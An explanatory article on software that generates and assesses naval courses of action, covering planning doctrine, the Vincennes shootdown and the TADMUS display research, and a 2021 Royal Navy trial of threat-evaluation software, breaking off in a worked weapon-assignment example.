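# Computer-generated courses of action in naval command: building scenarios, estimating consequences and recommending how to allocate ships, aircraft and weapons

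## How naval commanders plan, and which parts a computer can do

A course of action is one possible plan for carrying out a military mission. It states who does what, where, when and for what purpose. Naval staffs usually prepare several, think through what each would lead to, and present them to a commander, who chooses. Some command systems now generate alternative responses to a situation at sea, estimate their results, and recommend which ships, aircraft, sensors or weapons to assign. These systems are part of command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to direct assigned forces. The commander remains responsible for the decision and must judge whether to accept, change or reject a recommendation. How hard that is depends on which part of the planning the software did and how long the commander has to review the result.

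### Minutes in the operations room, days at headquarters

The watch team in a warship's operations room, which American sailors call the combat information center, works to the shortest deadlines. Its screens are full of tracks. A track is a detected ship or aircraft as the command system represents it, with its position, movement and presumed identity. The team has to settle what each track is before deciding whether to warn it, watch it or fire on it. A missile flying 5 metres above the waves stays below the horizon of a radar mounted 20 metres up until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, it then reaches the ship in about a minute and a half.

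A team with ninety seconds to act has no time to write a plan, so it relies on decisions that people made earlier: drills, the captain's standing orders, and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how a unit may use force. A team with no time to check a computer's advice is also very vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough checking or to miss what it fails to report.

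A fleet headquarters has hours or days to plan. The U.S. Navy organises its fleet headquarters as maritime operations centers. The U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025), a handbook for staff officers, divides their planning into three horizons. Current operations staff deal with "what is": they follow the shared picture of the area and bring the commander options when something important changes. Future operations planners deal with "what if", preparing for contingencies that branch off the current plan. Future plans staff work on "what's next", the next phase of the operation.

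Planners give the current operations staff a table called a decision support matrix. It lists events that would require a decision from the commander, the options in each case, and the information that would favour one option over another. When one of these events happens, the watch officers already have options to put forward. A course-of-action generator offers roughly the same kind of list, but people draw up the matrix in advance and have time to debate it.

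### From mission to orders

The U.S. Navy has released its planning doctrine, *Navy Planning* (2013), to the public, and faculty at the U.S. Naval War College have condensed the process into six steps. Other navies also use this process, including the Sri Lanka Navy, which teaches it with the same tests of a good plan.

Planners begin with mission analysis. They establish what higher headquarters wants, what it requires or forbids, which forces are available, and what they will have to assume. An unconfirmed assumption counts as a risk, and the handbook warns planners not to "assume away an enemy capability". This step produces the mission statement and the commander's intent, which shape the rest of the planning. The commander's intent briefly states the operation's purpose and desired end state, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits or they lose radio contact.

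Commanders should also say what risk they will accept, in more useful terms than "high" or "low". The War College faculty's model is Admiral Chester Nimitz's instruction before the Battle of Midway not to expose the force to attack by a superior enemy without a good prospect of inflicting greater damage. A programmer could turn most of that instruction into a rule comparing expected damage on both sides, but the admiral would have to define "good prospect".

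In the second step, course-of-action development, planners place generic ship and aircraft symbols on a chart wherever a task needs them, and only later replace the symbols with real units. The order is deliberate: it keeps people from fixating on a particular ship before they have a sound idea of the plan. They then arrange the timing and the chain of command, and check whether the plan needs rules of engagement that the commander does not yet have. Each candidate has to pass five tests:

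- Suitable: does it accomplish the mission, within the commander's intent and guidance?
- Feasible: can the available forces do it in the time and space available?
- Acceptable: is it worth the cost and risk, lawful, politically supportable, and consistent with the rules of engagement and any policy limits on civilian casualties?
- Distinguishable: does it really differ from the other candidates, for example in its main effort, its sequence or its use of reserves?
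- Complete: does it answer who, what, where, when, how and why, including supplies and the conditions for stopping?

Some of these criteria should be much easier to check by software than others. Feasibility depends largely on distances, speeds, fuel and stocks, and checking completeness is close to working through a checklist. A program that generates plans quickly can fail on distinguishability by producing a hundred plans that differ only in their departure times. Suitability and acceptability depend on what the commander meant and how much the commander values a result, so a program can test them only against what somebody has written down.

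The next step is wargaming, in which the planning team describes an action and a red cell, a group of staff officers who play a thinking enemy, reacts to it. The team then answers with a counteraction, which usually means repairing the plan. The red cell's job is to expose weaknesses, and the handbook explicitly states that its job is not to win.

The staff then compare the surviving options and the commander decides. The War College faculty call comparison a "subjective process" and advise staffs to list advantages and disadvantages without numbers. The commander may accept an option, modify it, combine parts of several, or reject them all and have the team start again. In the last two steps, the staff turn the decision into written orders and brief the people who will carry them out.

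Software for the comparison step has existed for decades. *Course-Of-Action Selection Tool (COAST)* (1994) describes a program that Larsen and Herman built at a Navy laboratory in San Diego for planners at U.S. Pacific Command. The planners supplied the options and criteria, and the program only combined their ratings of how important each criterion was and how likely each option was to satisfy it.

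Larsen and Herman's worked example is a relief operation in Bangladesh, with three options and ten criteria. Under the command's older method, planners ranked the options from 1 to 3 on each criterion (3 being best), doubled the ranks on the two most important criteria, and added everything up. The totals were 21, 33 and 18, so the second option won easily. But the totals hid weaknesses that Larsen and Herman thought a commander should see. The first option was weak in what it could do on site, and the third in how quickly forces could arrive. Their program took verbal ratings such as "likely" and "doubtful" and showed the weak cells in colour. It scored the second option at 92 per cent and the first at 86, and it treated gaps under 5 points as possibly due to chance. These percentages are still averages of human opinions and don't measure the odds of success.

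When time runs short, the U.S. Naval War College faculty tell staffs to shorten the planning steps rather than skip any. In practice, staffs develop fewer options, play out fewer enemy reactions, and perhaps wargame only one option that the commander has already picked. A program can produce the missing options and enemy reactions with little effort, which is probably the best argument for using one.

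### Three jobs for software

The systems that navies and their researchers have built do one or more of three jobs. Scenario construction sets out how a situation could develop, including what others may do in response. Consequence assessment estimates the results of a course of action, including losses, civilian harm and escalation. Allocation assigns limited ships, aircraft, sensors or weapons to tasks. Planners use scenarios in both mission analysis and the red cell, assess consequences mostly in the wargame, and allocate forces when they replace generic symbols with real ships.

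Commanders can plan this way even without an enemy, since in Sri Lanka Navy doctrine the adversary can be a force of nature. In an invented example, a cargo ship has lost its engine 24 nautical miles from a reef, and the wind is pushing it toward shore. A tug can reach it in 12 hours, and a frigate on fishery patrol can reach it in 3. The frigate cannot tow the ship to port, but it might halve the drift by getting a line aboard.

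Scenario construction gives at least two futures. If the wind holds, the ship drifts at 1.5 knots and strikes in 16 hours. If a forecast gale comes early, it drifts at 3 knots and strikes in 8. (A fuller set would include the crew restarting the engine, or the towline parting.) Consequence assessment works out each option in each future:

| Option | Wind holds | Gale comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Tug alone | Tug arrives 4 hours before grounding | Tug arrives 4 hours too late |
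| Tug and frigate | 17 hours to spare | 1 hour to spare |

Sending the tug alone is viable, meaning that the available forces, time and conditions allow it, but only if the wind holds. Sending both the tug and the frigate looks robust, meaning that it stays acceptable even if the assumption about the wind is wrong. However, it assumes that the frigate would slow the drift by half. If the frigate slowed it by only a quarter, an early gale would put the ship on the reef more than two hours before the tug arrived.

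Allocating the ships means weighing all this against the patrol that the frigate would abandon. Suppose a grounding counts as a loss of 100 units, the gap in the patrol counts as a loss of 10, and the chance of an early gale is 20 per cent. Sending the tug alone then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, against 10 for sending both, so the program recommends sending the frigate. If the grounding is instead valued at 40 and nothing else changes, the expected loss from sending the tug alone falls to 8, and the program recommends leaving the frigate on patrol. A commander who sees only the recommendation cannot tell that it depended on a value somebody typed in, perhaps months earlier.

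Several kinds of method can do these jobs. Optimisation searches the possible assignments for the one that maximises or minimises a chosen quantity, called the objective function (here, expected cost). Simulation runs a model of the situation many times, with different winds and towline failures, and counts how often the ship ends up on the reef. Game theory handles parties whose best choice depends on what the others do, such as a shipowner who refuses a tow in the hope of a cheaper offer. A language model, an AI system trained on text, drafts the plan from written instructions. It may do the drift arithmetic correctly or call a separate program for it, but a fluent plan doesn't prove that it did either.

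Whatever the method, estimates of consequences depend on the accuracy of the numbers behind them, and military numbers have often been unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), an Italian Army major's study of AI in planning, recalls the American use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even accurate counts could not have measured the other side's determination. The study also cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, who found that navies and armies consistently overestimate their weapons before using them in war. A simulation that uses peacetime figures for a missile's accuracy will overestimate the missile too, however precise its results look.

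### What is different at sea

Much of the public evidence on planning software comes from armies and air forces, and several features of naval work limit how much of it applies to navies.

Ships are few and expensive. A navy with six frigates may have two or three at sea, so one bad allocation can tie up a third or more of the available ships, with no reserve nearby. Transits are also long, since a ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles a day and takes about a week to travel 2,500. A program that revises its recommendation every few minutes is of little use to a ship that needs three days to turn back. Planners at the U.S. Naval War College consider time the most critical factor because nobody can recover it, and they find the interplay of time, space and force the hardest relationship to assess.

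Weather affects whether a helicopter can land, whether a boarding party can cross, and how far sonar reaches. Merchant ships and fishing boats keep moving through the area even in a crisis, so any plan to use weapons has to account for the civilians aboard them.

Communications also fail, or commanders shut them down to avoid giving away their position. Rear Adm. Susan BryerJoyner describes the normal condition as "disconnected, intermittent and limited" in GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026), and wants computing power and data held locally so that a headquarters can keep working without its satellite link. Local computing keeps the software running but does not update the information about where ships are. Two hours after its last reported position, a ship that makes 20 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square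 nautical miles. A recommendation based on that report should therefore show how old the report is.

### What navies now ask for

The U.S. Navy's current policy for making decisions faster is a seven-page strategy signed by the acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, and announced on 14 July 2026. In the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026), Cao describes the aim as an "AI-first" fleet that makes "faster, better decisions", and the Navy promises to push decisions about risk down to the lowest level. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reported that the strategy also requires the Navy to set up an AI War Council by the end of December 2026, with the power to approve in advance wartime changes to data sharing and AI deployment. The Navy plans to begin putting generative AI aboard ships by the same date.

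Its main measure is "mean time to effect", the time the Navy takes to turn operational data into a result in battle. According to the passages quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, a wartime footing means accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could mean agreement among offices or the match between an AI system's behaviour and what its users want. Either way, mean time to effect would improve if commanders approved bad recommendations more quickly. In the five doctrinal tests, speed counts only as part of feasibility.

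According to GovCIO Media & Research, BryerJoyner told a trade conference in April 2026 that the maritime operations centers were already using AI to generate courses of action by modelling possible responses to an adversary's moves. BryerJoyner described this as one of three active uses of AI in the centers. This is an official's description of a program, not a test result.

The Royal Australian Navy has put more weight on local fit. Its *RAS-AI Strategy 2040* (2020), where RAS-AI stands for robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence, warns that ready-made military products from allies do not always suit Australia's geography and maritime conditions. The warning applies well to allocation software, which has one navy's distances, ports and stocks built into it. The later *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025* (2024) also treats faster delivery as essential to keeping the navy's edge.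 So far the navy has adopted AI mainly for underwater surveillance and decision support, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026).

The best public source on what a navy wants from allocation advice is a May 2025 call for bids, described in DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers* (2025). The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wanted software to help maritime operations centers allocate satellites, aircraft and vessels. It asked for a confidence score on each track, and for recommendations that account for bandwidth, geography, sensor reliability, the availability of watch officers and the model's past performance. It also wanted users to be able to adjust objective functions and constraints in ordinary language. In the drifting ship example, a commander could then change how heavily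 a grounding counts and see the recommendation switch. The office wanted the model's decision-making to be "maximally interpretable and/or explainable", but left bidders to work out what an officer on watch would need to see.

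## The US Navy's decision display after the Vincennes shootdown

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, the U.S. Navy began researching what an officer on watch needs to see, long before the 2025 call for bids. All 290 people aboard the airliner died. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a set of oral histories by American diplomats, John Buche recalls hearing that toll on television that morning.

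### Accurate data and a wrong picture

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays and can track many aircraft at once. On the morning of the shootdown the ship was fighting Iranian small boats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship's hard turns to aim the other sent loose gear falling in the operations room. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, then took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. Both civil and military aircraft used the airfield.

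Rear Admiral William Fogarty and a small team reconstructed the next few minutes from the ship's data tapes. Their findings, with comments by senior commanders, make up the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about three minutes and forty seconds of that time, most of which he spent dealing with the boats.

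The crew made two errors, the first of which was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and an operator on Vincennes read a reply in a military code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that the operator had left the equipment reading replies from near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner sent only a code that civil aircraft use. The ship's main computers never held a military code for this track, but the crew had labelled the track an F-14 and did not correct the label.

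The second error was the altitude. The tapes show the airliner climbing until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. But when it was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began announcing that it was descending, and three others in the room came to believe this too. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout on his own console, which would have shown a climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The large screens that Rogers relied on could not display altitude in real time.

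Navy medical officers suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the error. People who are sure that a track is an attacking fighter may unconsciously distort new data to fit that belief. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might have called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or misread one number as the other. The commanders who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded U.S. forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one item would have settled the question in the time left.

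According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself had at first passed on to the public the claim that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor, when it was climbing and inside the corridor.

The inquiry's judgements about blame deserve some caution because the military was investigating its own mistake. Fogarty found no negligence aboard the ship, and Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran. The tape data are more reliable, and they support the finding that matters most for display design. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's computers had been his only source of information.

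Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that its displays needed "human engineering". He wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and some sign on the large screen of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended a study of how stress affects crews who work with such systems. The Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran for about nine years. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, describe the prototype display that came out of it. (They misdate the shootdown to 1986.)

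The programme also took account of the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark. The ship's captain judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat and held fire, and the aircraft attacked, killing part of the crew. A display that only made captains slower to shoot would have reduced the risk of mistaken shootdowns but increased the risk of failing to stop a real attack.

### How officers decide when minutes count

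The designers began by finding out how officers make these decisions. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) examined the decisions made by the anti-air warfare officers of an Aegis cruiser, the strategies they use and the cues they rely on. Morrison and colleagues report from this study that 87 per cent of the exchanges of information used to assess a situation involved feature matching, in which an officer compares a track's behaviour with patterns from experience. Another 12 per cent involved story generation, in which the officer builds an explanation for odd or conflicting facts. When choosing what to do, officers recognised a tactic that fitted the situation under the rules of engagement in 94 per cent of cases, and worked out a broader strategy from past experience in the other 6 per cent.

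These numbers fit the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision making. In this theory, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, recalls an action that usually works for that type, and imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work here. If it wouldn't, the expert adjusts it or tries another before acting. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) presents the theory alongside other accounts of how experienced people decide in real settings. In one of its examples, a fire commander makes a series of decisions at a four-storey apartment building without ever listing options and scoring them. He sees through a basement window that a laundry chute is alight and sends crews in to fight the fire from the floors above. When they report that it has already spread past them, he calls for a second unit and switches his own crew to searching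 for residents.

Most earlier decision aids assumed that people compare options against weighted criteria, roughly as Larsen and Herman's program did. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) considered this unrealistic for experienced officers deciding in real time, who had no time to rate every option and no good way to assign the weights.

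Hutchins and colleagues accepted that comparing options may suit inexperienced people facing an unfamiliar problem, and a fleet headquarters with days to plan also has time for it. In the operations room, though, the difficulty is often in working out what is happening, before anyone chooses a response. A list of three good ways to engage an F-14 would not have helped Rogers, because the aircraft his crew had identified as an F-14 was an airliner.

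Recognition can also fail, as it did on the Vincennes. Rogers noted that the aircraft was flying lower than the airliners he had seen before and was three or four miles off the centre of the air corridor, when airliners normally kept to the centre. Together with the supposed military code, these details seemed to match a fighter. So the 87 per cent figure describes what officers do, but doesn't show that they do it well.

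In baseline tests with the existing displays, experienced officers lost track of the situation through ordinary mistakes. They recalled track 7003 as track 7033, or attributed an action to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first judgement of a track for the whole scenario, regardless of later information, and some remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one. Nobody in the simulator was under fire, so the altitude error on Vincennes may have required less combat stress than the inquiry supposed.

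### What the display showed

The display was for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf. It covered one ship defending itself against aircraft near a coast. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the six modules of the version the Navy later tested.

Three parts of the display, in the upper half of the screen, supported quick decisions about a single track. Track Summary gave properly labeled bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, along with the system's assessment of whether the track was a threat. Track History (later renamed Track Profile) plotted the aircraft's current and past altitudes against its distance from the ship, so the crew could see a climb without having to remember an earlier altitude and subtract. It also showed the weapon ranges of both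 the aircraft and the ship. The second version of the display added an arrow for rising, level or falling altitude, which was close to what Crowe had asked for.

Response Manager, the third quick module, showed planned actions on a chart like a project planner's bar chart, except that the horizontal scale was the track's distance from the ship. Each bar stood for one action, such as issuing a warning, illuminating the aircraft with radar or readying the self-defence systems. The ends of the bar marked the earliest and latest points at which that action would be effective, and a pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft came closer. In an invented example, the bar for a warning runs from 30 nautical miles to 20. An aircraft flying at 383 knots, the airliner's speed when the missile hit, would cover that distance in about 94 seconds, and one flying twice as fast would take about 47.

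The designers built Response Manager because most of the errors in their baseline tests were omissions. Teams failed to take defensive measures, or skipped steps that the rules of engagement required, because they were keeping a long queue of tasks for many tracks in their heads. The module kept track of these tasks for them. Its bars came from doctrine and the ship's own battle orders, not from courses of action it generated itself, so its prompts could be no better than the plans people had written beforehand.

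In the lower half, a module called Comparison to Normal Values used coloured squares to mark how well each of eight features of a track fitted the profile of a known threat. Another listed the tracks in order of priority, with alerts. The remaining module, Basis for Assessment, was the most direct answer to scenario fulfillment. For a given hypothesis, such as "threat", it listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it, and the assumptions that an officer would have to make to accept it anyway. Filled in with facts from the Vincennes inquiry, the panel for "threat" might have looked like this:

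| Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Took off from an airfield that fighters use | Climbing | The pilot hears the warnings and ignores them |
| Heading for the ship and getting closer | Inside a civil air corridor | A fighter is attacking with its radar off |
| No answer to repeated radio warnings | Sending a code that airliners use | It carries a weapon that can hit a ship |

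The third column, which lists assumptions, is unusual. Conflicting evidence can leave an officer unable to decide, but the officer can sometimes check an assumption. Morrison and colleagues give the example of sending a friendly aircraft to see whether the track is carrying a weapon, though Rogers had no aircraft close enough to look. The column also keeps missing data visible. No answer on the radio is evidence of hostility only if the pilot was listening, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot probably wasn't monitoring the distress frequency during the climb.

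A module like this still depends on its inputs. On Vincennes, it would have taken the correct altitude and civil code from the ship's computers, but it might also have used the F-14 label that the crew had typed in.

### Why the designers did not automate the decision

Morrison and colleagues wanted the system to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, and decided that it should not filter or heavily process the data. One reason was that the data often don't show whether an aircraft is a threat. According to Hutchins and colleagues, an officer with full information would use about twelve variables to judge an aircraft's identity and intent, and threats and non-threats overlap on most of them. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat. The Airbus was between those heights, where altitude is little help.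 An algorithm can put such a track in a category, but somebody first has to decide how to weigh the risk of another attack like the one on the Stark against the risk of another shootdown like the Vincennes's.

The second reason came from research on displays. Human factors specialists distinguish a command display, which tells the user what to do, from a status display, which shows the conditions that would justify doing it. Hutchins and colleagues cite experiments in which status displays gave people a more accurate understanding of the system they were watching. Someone who sees only the word "engage" has to work out the reasons for it before trusting it, and may not have time. Officers who tried early versions of the display also wanted access to the raw data whenever they had to decide whether to fire.

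The finished prototype was less neutral than these principles suggest. It labelled tracks as threats or non-threats and ranked them by priority, and a ranking steers attention even when the display hides nothing. Response Manager openly combined commands with reasons, since the bar stated the action and the aircraft's position against it showed the reason. It never recommended which weapon to assign, a task for which the Royal Navy has tried using software. The officers in the later experiment noticed the system's judgements and asked to be able to override its priorities and threat assessments.

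### Eight teams in a simulator

To test the display, Morrison and colleagues brought eight expert teams to a simulated operations room in San Diego. Each team worked through four scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many tracks in a short time and several of unclear intent. Every team trained on both systems and completed two practice runs.

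Observers noted once a minute whether the two senior officers were attending to the new display, and found that they were in 66 per cent of the samples. The researchers then compared performance with and without it:

| Measure | Result with the display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, early in the scenario | More |
| Critical contacts identified, midway | More |
| Critical contacts identified, late | No clear difference |
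| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Tracks warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer |

The researchers paused at set times to ask the officers which contacts were most critical, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. There was no difference late in the scenario, probably because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then. Spotting them earlier still matters because it leaves a captain with options other than firing.

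The result on warnings and illumination is harder to interpret. Both are provocative acts, and the researchers had predicted that teams with a better picture would delay them. When they found no difference, they suggested that warnings may be a poor measure, since a captain with a good picture might reasonably not warn an aircraft that looked harmless. If this is right, the number of warnings can't count for or against the display, because a team might give few out of good judgement or many out of good discipline.

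Team members also talked to each other less, regardless of who started the exchange. About a fifth of all messages were meant to clear up confusion, and teams using the display sent fewer of these about speed and altitude, electronic emissions, and which track was which. They asked just as often where a track was on the map, because the prototype was not linked to the map. They also kept asking what had already happened to a track because, according to the researchers, the tested version did not show which actions the team had taken or how aircraft had responded to warnings. These gaps make the result more convincing, since questions became rarer only where the display supplied the answer. On Vincennes, a petty officer had passed the false altitude by voice to an adviser to the captain, so moving such numbers onto a screen was sensible.

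The officers rated the display's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average, and the designers used many of the officers' suggestions in the second version. Few officers had used the coloured squares in the Comparison to Normal Values module as intended, so the designers dropped them, even though they had built that module more explicitly for feature matching than any other.

These results come from only eight teams. The researchers' statistical test of sensor messages appears to treat the runs as sixteen separate pairs, two from each team. Two pairs from the same team are not independent, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the significance level implies. The people who designed the display also ran the test, and the officers knew when they had it. The simulator was of medium fidelity. The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules one at a time, so it is unclear whether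 Response Manager, the altitude plot or simply tidier labels produced the gains. The version they tested was not the improved one that most of their paper describes.

A bigger gap is that the published results do not count how often teams fired on a neutral or friendly aircraft, the kind of mistake that started the programme. They do show that teams took more defensive action and recognised threats earlier, both of which would have helped the Stark. The evidence on mistaken firing is the opinion of the officers, who rated Basis for Assessment highly for avoiding it.

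Both officers, however, spent most of their time on the quick summaries in the upper half of the display and did not look much at Basis for Assessment, in the lower half. They valued it when the data conflicted and they had time to read. Crist estimated that the captain of Vincennes actually had less than a minute to decide. A list of evidence and assumptions may therefore be most useful a few minutes before the decision, when a team first labels a track, or to a second officer who has no other job at that moment.

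### The second version and the fleet

The second version spread over two touch screens and had its own map. A row of buttons ran along the bottom, one for each high-priority track, and the buttons moved as the priorities changed. Dylan Schmorrow, a Navy lieutenant, tested how easily people could use the display. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) set three goals: users should complete 90 per cent of their tasks, find the display at least "somewhat easy" to use, and be at least "somewhat satisfied" with it. The display missed the first two goals and met the third, and every participant reported enjoying it. People can like a display and still fail to complete tasks on it, which is a reason to give the 5.97 from the earlier experiment less weight than the measurements of what teams did.

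By then a larger experiment was under way. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had the display and special training with eight that had neither. The participants were students at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, less senior than the experts in the first study. Each team would face four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The training covered decision making and teamwork, and the teams used the display to replay their practice runs and discuss where they had gone wrong. Johnston and colleagues also tracked the eyes of each team's tactical action officer, which would have shown fairly precisely which officers read Basis for Assessment and when.

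If the trained teams did better, the design could not easily show whether the cause was the display, the five and a half hours of training, or both. Five teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedures. Johnston and colleagues published in June 1999, when half of the main teams had yet to be run, so their paper contains a plan and a progress report but no results.

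Schmorrow mentions a formal test aboard a ship planned for 1999. Johnston and colleagues instead say that parts of the display were going into the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a console under development in another Navy research project. Neither account establishes that a ship ever went to sea with the TADMUS display in use.

The console was also meant to let a smaller team do the same air defence work. That changes what the display has to do, because a smaller team has fewer people to check an aircraft's altitude, and each of them has more tracks to watch. A larger team does not guarantee that someone will check, since nobody on Vincennes looked at the correct altitude even though it was available to several people.

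## The Royal Navy's trial of automated weapon assignment advice

In May 2021 the Royal Navy tested software at sea that advised operators which weapon to use against an incoming missile, advice the post-Vincennes display had not given. The trial was part of Formidable Shield, a three-week NATO air and missile defence exercise off north-west Scotland. The destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster each carried two programs. STARTLE monitored the air picture and alerted operators to possible threats, and SYCOIEA evaluated the threats and advised on how to counter them. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* reported that the Navy tested both against a supersonic missile threat.

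The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) described the exercise as a test against weapons including sea-skimming missiles flying at twice the speed of sound. At that speed a missile covers 28 kilometres, the radar horizon in the earlier example, in about 40 seconds.

### Two programs on two ships

The British company Roke developed STARTLE with funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. Roke (2016) announced a third phase of the work and described algorithms that imitate the human fear response. According to Roke's *What is STARTLE®?*, a detector reacts to anything threatening or out of place and triggers an analyser, which investigates. The program can also direct sensors to collect more data, and an operator can check the reasoning behind an alert.

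SYCOIEA came from the IT company CGI. Its name stands for System Coordinating Integrated Effect Assignment (Scott, 2021, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*). The program evaluates threats and assigns weapons for a single ship or a group. Both programs ran on computing infrastructure that BAE Systems had built to work with the ships' combat management systems, the software crews use to view sensor data and control weapons.

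The government described SYCOIEA as building on STARTLE. If that means SYCOIEA took its list of threats from STARTLE, a false alarm from STARTLE could lead SYCOIEA to recommend firing at something that was not a threat, even if SYCOIEA's own calculations were correct.

### What officials claimed and what they published

According to Scott, Dstl went to the exercise to evaluate the software's performance and benefit in realistic conditions and to gather live data. It presumably took measurements, but the public evidence consists of remarks by officials and sailors. The Royal Navy said SYCOIEA let teams identify missiles and choose a weapon "more quickly than even the most experienced operator". It didn't say how much time the software saved, who the operator was, or how often the advice was wrong. The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published any performance figures since.

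The most specific remark came from Leading Seaman Sean Brooks of HMS Lancaster, who said he identified missile threats faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". He seems to describe an informal race between himself, using the software, and colleagues without it. His account is encouraging, but it is one person's impression. The crews were also on a missile range for a missile defence exercise, so they had good reason to expect missiles. Identifying threats quickly in those conditions is little evidence of how the software would treat an airliner that strayed towards the ship.

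The government's claim that this was the Royal Navy's first use of AI at sea is also too broad. Lieutenant Commander Adam Leveridge, Lancaster's weapon engineer officer, said that people had experimented with AI before and that the live missiles were the new element. Roke also mentioned an earlier sea trial of STARTLE with the Royal Navy.

Alasdair Gilchrist, Dstl's programme manager, said the team could "prove the A.I. works in the labs" and was pleased to get it into sailors' hands. The trial showed that engineers could install both programs on two different classes of warship and run them during a live exercise, but it did not establish whether a captain should follow the programs' advice.

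### How threat evaluation and weapon assignment work

*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes air defence as a loop of four tasks: assessing the threats, selecting which ones to engage, assigning weapons to them, and checking the results.

Threat evaluation estimates how likely each object is to strike something the defender is protecting. One model classifies the object as a type, such as a missile, fighter or drone, which gives a rough idea of its range and effectiveness. Another estimates its intent from behaviour such as its trajectory and distance from the defended area. Designers often combine such clues in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that the program updates as evidence arrives.

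Weapon assignment then divides the available resources among the threats. A resource here is anything the ship can use once against a threat, such as an interceptor missile. The standard static model, which makes all the assignments at once, looks for the plan with the smallest expected loss:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $j$ labels the threats, and the sum runs over all of them.
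- $i$ labels the resources, and the product runs over all of them.
- $V_j$ is the value of threat $j$, which here means the loss if it gets through.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that resource $i$ stops threat $j$.
- $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the plan assigns resource $i$ to threat $j$, and 0 if it doesn't.

The plan must assign every resource to exactly one threat. For each resource assigned to a threat, the formula multiplies in the chance that it fails, $1-p_{ij}$. A resource assigned elsewhere has an exponent of 0, so it contributes a factor of 1 and changes nothing. The product is therefore the chance that every resource sent against the threat fails. Multiplying it by the threat's value and adding up all the threats gives the expected loss. (The multiplication assumes that the resources fail independently. If two interceptors miss because both relied on the same bad radar data, the second was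 worth less than the formula implies.)

Suppose a ship has two identical resources and faces two threats. Each resource has a 0.7 chance of stopping threat 1 and a 0.5 chance of stopping threat 2. The table gives the expected loss for each plan under two sets of threat values:

| Plan | Values 10 and 6 | Values 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One on each threat | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.0 | 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.0 |
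| Both on threat 1 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 6 = 6.9 | 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 2 = 2.9 |
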